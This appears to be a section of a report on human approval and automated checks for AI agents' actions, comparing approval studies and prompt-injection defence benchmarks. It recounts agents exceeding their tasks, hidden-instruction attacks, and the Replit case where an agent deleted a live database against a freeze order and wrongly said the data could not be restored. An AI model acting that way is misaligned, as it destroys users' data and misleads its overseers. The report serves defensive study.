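Suppose a company's control refers the €48,000 payment to an accounts clerk. The clerk might notice that account 7731 is new, phone the supplier and refuse the payment, or might click "approve" between other tasks without checking the account. A person reviews the payment either way, but the review protects the company's money only if the clerk makes that check.

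### What the approver needs

Malka Sprung's working paper for GOLDAi expects a bank to design and test human review as a control. Besides a proven identity, authority, evidence and a record, an approver needs enough time and must be able to identify the rule that applies. Sprung doesn't list the freedom to refuse separately, but nobody can decide independently without it. In the invoice case, the conditions separate a real check from a routine click:

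| Condition | Real check | Routine click |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The clerk logs in under their own name | Several clerks share a login |
| Delegated authority | The company has authorized this clerk to approve new accounts | Anyone who can open the screen can approve |
| Relevant evidence | The screen shows that the account is new and unverified | The screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount |
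| Time | The clerk can spend 15 minutes on a phone call | The clerk has 200 more requests to clear by noon |
| Freedom to refuse | The clerk can hold the payment without penalty | A manager complains about every late payment |
| Record | The clerk notes whom they called and which rule applied | The system stores the time of the click |

People who approve agents' actions often lack the evidence to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval.

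The evidence shown to an approver should include what the agent did earlier. An approver who sees only a polite email to an outside address has no reason to refuse it, but might refuse if they also saw that the agent had just read a merger file. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that someone could lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless but together break a rule.

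Reviewers also need to make clear what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the clerk refuses the €48,000 payment, the agent might propose two payments of €24,000 to the same account, so the clerk needs a way to block all payments to that account.

### How often people approve

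Most of the data comes from programmers, because coding agents regularly ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a later figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The figures come from Anthropic's records of its own users, and the company published them to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check.

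By June 2026, 62% of those users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

Surveys suggest that many approvals get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven kinds of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

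In the survey of 203 developers, however, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than the rest with six of the seven kinds of action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the results give a bank little reason to assume that its staff will be careful because the work is important.

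Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely, but a diff also gives an approver something concrete to check.

### Planting a dangerous request

Two separate problems can make people approve a bad action. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it.

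To test human approvers, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

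Fatigue could explain the decline, but about five in six testers approved the command even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the approvals. Automation bias probably accounts for part of the rest. The experiment can't show how much, because no comparison group judged the same commands without an agent proposing them. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable.

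Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results in an easier setting. US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and saw an unrequested action in more than a third of them. An accounts clerk may see one fraudulent payment in a thousand, which makes it harder to stay alert.

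### What an approval rate can't show

An approval rate of 97% would be reasonable if 97% of the requests deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 30, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate, but catches only about one dangerous request and blocks about 29 harmless ones.

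It can also be unclear whether an approval was a mistake. In Yan's study, 88% of the participants who had to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't include the call, but many of them may have welcomed it.

Hospitals have studied this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these overrides. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of warnings, depending on the study. Where experts assessed the overrides, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. An override may be appropriate if, for example, the patient has already taken the drug safely or the doctor plans to monitor the patient.

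A high override rate can reflect poor warnings, as data from one large teaching hospital show. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, of which doctors overrode 88.2%. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of all the warnings, and the software often didn't account for relevant facts about the patient.

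But irrelevant warnings can hide important ones. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. The lesson about measurement also applies to agent approval, even though medical software warns about the doctor's own decision instead of proposing one. A company can learn how well its approvers work only by checking individual decisions or planting test requests, as Anthropic did. Sprung adds that repeated overrides should prompt a review of the rules, since the rules may be wrong.

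### How many reviewers would a company need?

Suppose a company's agents propose 20,000 actions a day, the control refers 5% of them to people, and each review takes two minutes. The daily workload is

20,000 × 0.05 × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes,

or about 33 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company needs six reviewers. Two minutes is enough to compare an invoice with an order but not to phone a supplier. If every referral needed a 15-minute call, the workload would be 250 hours.

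Referring fewer actions saves time but lets more dangerous ones through without review. Anthropic published error rates for two settings of the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. The cautious setting flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The permissive setting flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 20 of the company's 20,000 daily actions are dangerous, and the control refers everything that the classifier flags, these rates give:

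| Setting | Actions referred | Hours of review | Dangerous actions never referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,717 | 57 | 1.3 |
| Permissive | 97 | 3 | 3.4 |

The cautious setting therefore takes 54 more hours a day to show a reviewer about two more dangerous actions. The exact numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic measured the misses on just 52 real cases, all from programming.

The longer queue may also cause reviewers to miss a larger share of the dangerous actions they see. Suppose they catch 90% of those actions under the permissive setting, which stops about 15 of the 20. Under the cautious setting they see more dangerous actions, but if the workload lowers their catch rate to 70%, they stop only 13. The cautious setting stops more only if reviewers still catch at least 80%. A company that refers more actions for review without adding reviewers could therefore end up less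 safe.

### Every action, risky actions or the policy?

A company can ask people to approve every action, approve only the risky ones, or write rules for software to apply. Yan compared a version of each design. In the second, a model decided which actions to refer to a person. In the third, participants chose in advance "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

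| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Approve what a model refers | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

**Requiring approval for every action** avoids having to predict which actions will be dangerous, and it did best in Yan's study. It is practical for an agent that makes a few payments a day, but reviewing 20,000 actions a day at two minutes each would take 667 hours, and the evidence from programmers suggests that many people would stop reading the requests or turn them off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, though interrupting can't stop a payment that has already gone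 out.

**Approving only high-risk actions** saves people's attention for decisions that matter. Programmers seem to want this. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions, though they may reject plans over taste rather than safety.

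Under this design, nobody sees a dangerous action that the filter misses. Even a perfect filter depends on the people who review the actions it refers. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of them. Letting each employee decide what counts as risky would also lead to inconsistent decisions. The developers in the survey differed widely in how much autonomy they gave their agents, and the individual developer explained much more of the variation than the kind of work did.

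People writing and reviewing a policy can think without a queue of requests in front of them. Two people can debate a rule about new bank accounts, test it on past payments and then apply it to every payment. But a mistake in the rule also affects every payment, and the rule can't handle situations its writers never considered.

Yan's poor results for this design mostly show what happens when people avoid making a rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to decide on those actions later. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, more than in either of the other groups. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The categories were also too broad for good rules, because a ban on spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride that the task required. Yan assigned some participants to this group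 without randomization, and the difference from the model-referral group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A company's finance staff, with narrower rules and more time, might do much better.

When there are many payments, the best arrangement is probably for people to write hard blocks for what they can define, such as payments to unverified accounts, and to review a small number of cases that require judgment. Soft blocks are a poor substitute when people can dismiss them all at once, as the Citigroup trader did.

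### Does accountability need a person at the moment of action?

One reason to have a person approve each consequential action is responsibility. An approver who knew the facts and could have refused can answer for the decision afterward, while the person who wrote a general rule may never have imagined the case. An approver may also notice something that isn't in the data, such as a supplier who sounds evasive on the phone.

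Sprung told the FSB that human accountability works better when people design rules, translate them into software and handle referrals than when they only review outputs in real time. This is convincing for routine actions, because a clerk who approves 1,000 requests a day can be blamed for a bad one they had no realistic chance of catching. A company can instead record who approved each change to a rule, name the person responsible for the rule, and hold that person to account when it permits a theft.

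Human approval is more likely to make an action safer when the approver can learn something the software can't. A supervisor who walks to a storage tank before signing an entry permit adds evidence to the decision, and so does a clerk who phones the supplier. A clerk who sees only the fields that the software has already checked adds very little, even though the log will contain a person's name. Where the law requires human oversight or a particular person's approval, the company must provide it even if it adds little, but it can still decide what that person sees and how many requests they handle.

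## What have tests and incidents shown about automated checks?

A clerk who clears 1,000 requests a day will get tired and miss some bad ones, which is a good reason to let software make the routine decisions. But software can be slow, refuse legitimate work or let some requests reach the bank unchecked. Most tests of these problems come from the people who designed the checks, and some tests measure only whether the software does what its designer specified.

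### Speed and coverage on one workstation

Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single Apple M1 computer with 256 policies. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds, including the time to rewrite the request in standard form, judge it and store the record. One worker process handled 7,800 actions a minute. A company whose agents propose 20,000 actions a day needs about 14 a minute on average, so the decision itself is fast enough. The figures don't include the time to fetch facts from other systems, such as a supplier register.

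Faramesh also withstood every listed attempt to get around it. All 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a new action. When 64 workers sent the same request a total of one million times, the action never ran twice.

One result is hard to reconcile with the others. Fatmi defines coverage as

1 − (executions without a valid permission ÷ all attempts to execute),

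and he measured 0.9993 in normal operation. Read literally, this means that seven in every 10,000 attempts ended with an action running without permission. At 20,000 actions a day, a control that Fatmi calls non-bypassable would let 14 unauthorized actions through daily.

He attributes the gap to faults that the test software injected and to deliberately malformed requests. But a rejected request never runs, so it can't lower coverage under his formula. Either some of those requests ran, which means enforcement failed, or the software counted rejected requests as executions, which means the number doesn't measure coverage. In either case, 0.9993 isn't evidence that nobody can bypass the control.

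The tests also relied on a service that Fatmi had programmed to refuse any request without a permission, so they don't show whether a company's own payment service would do the same.

### Tests with the designers' own answers

EBL-Core passed all of its tests too. The software gave the expected answer in 34 fixed cases and 15 checks on how permissions expire, lapse or get used up. In each of 100 further trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation raced against a payment, and no payment went through after the revocation.

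Wu and colleagues wrote the rules, the software and the expected answers, so a perfect score means the three agree. The test cases were still useful during development, when they exposed a disagreement between the program that makes decisions and the program that verifies them. The two gave different reasons for refusing a request with an empty target, and the developers fixed this.

Wu and colleagues don't infer from these results that the software is ready for production, has been proved correct, or would make a company that installed it secure. They don't count their verifier as an independent implementation, because it shares some code with the program it checks. They also make no claims about speed, since the tests covered one type of transfer and kept everything in one computer's memory.

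Tang and colleagues gave SAGE-Fin a larger test of the same kind, with 616 cases they had written themselves. No language model took part, because the cases were already in structured form. The full design matched the expected decision every time. The comparison with simpler designs is more informative:

| Design | Approved, out of 587 cases that the full policy refuses |
|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 294 |
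| Typed permissions, checked only when issued | 61 |
| Full design, checked again when used | 0 |

Tang and colleagues point out that the zero is true by definition. The 61 approvals are cases that only the second check refuses, so they show what rechecking can add. But the cases were designed to bring out such differences, so their number doesn't measure how often a permission goes stale at a real firm.

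A system can also get a perfect score despite a known gap. SAGE-Fin's prototype can't yet stop someone from using a permission twice for the same action, so a company could lose €96,000 on a payment instead of €48,000.

### Attacks stopped and work left undone

A benchmark is a harder test of an automated check when the check's developers did not write it. AgentDojo, the standard test of attacks that use hidden instructions, simulates banking, travel, messaging and office software. It has 97 ordinary tasks and, in its current version, 949 cases that include an attack. It measures whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

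The control in *Progent* (2025) enforces rules that a language model writes for each task. In its designers' revised test with GPT-4o, the control cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). The agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks with the control, down from 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed 61.3% of tasks, up from 54.0%, probably because fewer attacks diverted it.

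The quality of the rules mattered. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, rules written by a model cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped every attack.

Palumbo and colleagues also used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Their results without the added prompting defense show how much the choice of rules can cost:

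| Control | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each task | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| FORGE, with rules about what the user asked for and where an action's details came from | 1.7% | 57.3% |
| FORGE, with strict rules on information flow | 1.5% | 32.2% |

The same software enforced the rules in the last two rows, so the 25-point difference in completed tasks comes from the rules alone. The strict version blocks any consequential action once untrusted text enters the agent's context. The other version allows the action if the user requested it and its target came from an acceptable source. Agents completed far fewer tasks under the strict version, which stopped almost no additional attacks.

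The value of these controls depends on how common and how expensive attacks are. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks and ten of them contain an attack. At the rates in the table, FORGE's less strict rules would prevent about 2.4 successful attacks and leave about 2,170 more tasks unfinished, or roughly 920 for each attack prevented. If an employee needs ten minutes to finish each task, preventing one attack takes about 150 hours of work. A company might accept this to save €48,000, but not to prevent a €40 refund. The simple list of tools would leave about 310 tasks unfinished for each attack prevented.

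Task completion is only a rough measure of wrongful refusals, because an agent may recover from a wrongful refusal and finish anyway, or fail for reasons unrelated to the control. But a test without ordinary tasks is worse, because a control that refused everything would get a perfect score. *AgentCap* (2026) avoids this problem by adding 51 cases without an attack to InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases.

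### Reruns by rival designers

Results can change when someone else runs the test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing control, reran Progent's released software on AgentDojo:

| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |

CaMeL, a research system that keeps untrusted data from influencing what the agent does, stopped every attack but completed less than a third of the ordinary tasks. Progent did worse in this test than in its designers' own, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding and 61% of ordinary tasks completed. The rerun used different attacks and adapted the software to a new setup, which may explain the decline. A rival system's designers ran it, and they have an interest in the comparison.

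*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a much closer result between its own control and Progent. In a matched comparison, neither let any attack succeed, and their task completion rates under attack differed by less than two percentage points in both banking and office work.

A separate test in *Bounded Agents* comes closer to measuring the check itself, because it fed the attacker's tool calls directly to the check, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. Most benchmarks also credit a check with stopping attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. In 609 test cases, 18 attacks succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a particular combination of actions.

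A check can also stop attacks by interfering with most of an agent's tool calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested small language models as judges of each call. The strictest version cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 cases, but it intervened in 78% of all calls. A lighter version intervened in 12% of calls but had a statistically reliable effect in only one of the four simulated environments.

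The strict judge's drawback is clearest in the office tasks. No attack succeeded with or without it, but the agent completed 16.3% of tasks with the judge, compared with 26.4% without it.

### When refusals improve the work

A refusal can also help an agent finish its task. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. They translated an airline's and a retailer's written rules into code, then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 164 tasks. Each model attempted every task four times with the coded check and four times without it, and had the written rules in both conditions.

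| Tasks | Completed without control | Completed with control |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, all models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 only | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline, Gemini only | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Retail, all models | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The control blocked 246 tool calls in 199 of its 1,968 runs, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those 199. A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can correct its mistake. For example, if it tries to cancel a ticket against the rules, the reservation remains intact and the agent can explain the rule to the customer. The short rules in *Reason Less, Verify More* helped for the same reason.

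The gains were largest for GPT-5.2, which made more of these mistakes on the airline tasks. A company shouldn't expect the same improvement from a model that already follows the rules.

Task scores can also hide violations. In 17 of the retail runs without the control, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules forbid. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. A bank that judged its agents only by completed work could miss the same kind of violation.

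The written rules allow only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues didn't code this rule into the control. The agents broke it in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, whether the control was on or off.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested five agents that work together to assess drug safety. The rules required approval before an agent could query drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 runs without the control, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With the control, no unapproved query went through. The agents answered correctly in all 15 runs either way, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with the control, compared with 59.4 seconds without it.

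The test was a modest success. It shows that software can make agents follow a procedure, but not that the approval protected anyone, since the drug labels are public and the agents got approval by calling a registration tool, repeatedly if necessary.

### Less to gain with newer models

Many of these tests used GPT-4o, which is much easier to hijack than current models. In *Progent*, only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded without any added defense, and the control cut that to 0.5%.

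*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a control on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two 2026 models. No attack succeeded against either model even without the control, so the control couldn't improve the score. It blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker's purpose. Each condition had only 20 attacked cases, so zero successes is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%.

The control also refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. In a real accounts office, the control could refer such a payment to an employee, so the bill might still be paid after a phone call.

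As models get better at ignoring hostile instructions, a check prevents fewer attacks that rely on them, but it may refuse just as many legitimate actions. The models' improvement doesn't protect against an email that gives false bank details for a supplier, because it contains no hostile instruction to ignore.

### Failures in actual use

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database while he was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

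The freeze on changes existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent had permission to alter the live database, and nothing outside the model held the destructive command for approval. A rule blocking changes to the live database during a freeze would have been easy to write, because it wouldn't have depended on the agent's reasons for making a change.

Replit's remedy was closer to access control than to execution governance. An agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete the live data, so the company doesn't have to check each command. But someone eventually has to move finished work to the live system, and checking individual actions is more useful then.

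Tang and colleagues describe three less dramatic failures at a digital-asset platform, all from before it installed SAGE-Fin:

- A customer asked how to reset their identity verification, discussed another problem, and then asked again. The agent repeated its earlier answer without considering that the situation had changed.
- The agent quoted a customer a fee from a general schedule, although the customer's own fee depended on their account tier.
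- A repeated inquiry reached the end of an automated process and moved on, although the system had no record of where to send it next.

A second analyst confirmed that the platform's existing system had caught none of them. The fee quote is the clearest case for checking actions before they take effect, since software could have required current account data before the agent made a commitment. The repeated answer is a weaker example because it was factually correct, and a customer who asks the same question twice may want to hear the answer again.

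Tang and colleagues worked out afterward what SAGE-Fin's rules would have required in each case, but they never ran SAGE-Fin on the original conversations. The three failures show a need for better controls, but whether SAGE-Fin would have worked remains unknown.

Knight Capital and Citigroup both had checks in place during their large trading failures, but Knight Capital's didn't cover the faulty router's output and Citigroup's allowed most of the mistaken orders.

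### What a trial in a working bank would need

SAGE-Fin's control on customer replies later handled real requests at the same platform. An operational team separate from the developers reviewed it and judged it very useful, and users' feedback was also positive. Tang and colleagues say the platform allowed them to disclose only the general conclusion, and they give no rates of wrongful refusals or prevented errors. SAGE-Fin's controls on trades and policy changes remain prototypes.

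This is the only evidence from live use in these evaluations, and it includes no comparison with similar requests handled without the control. None of the tests measured losses at a working bank with and without a check, or put a check between an agent and a reactor, a train or a chemical plant.

A bank could test the check by first running it on real payment requests without letting it block anything. Reviewers who didn't know the check's decisions would judge which payments should have gone ahead. The bank could then count the harmful payments the check would have stopped, the legitimate ones it would have delayed, and the payments that never reached it. Tang and colleagues propose a similar test that replays past cases and uses independent judgments, but they haven't yet carried it out.

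Such a trial would have to be large. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 payments contain about ten frauds, and a check that catches eight of them may not be reliably better than one that catches six. The bank could add test payments to get more cases, but it would need to base them on its own past losses to avoid testing only the frauds its rules already describe. A chemical plant could run test commands in a simulator, where wrongly refusing to start a cooling pump would harm nobody.
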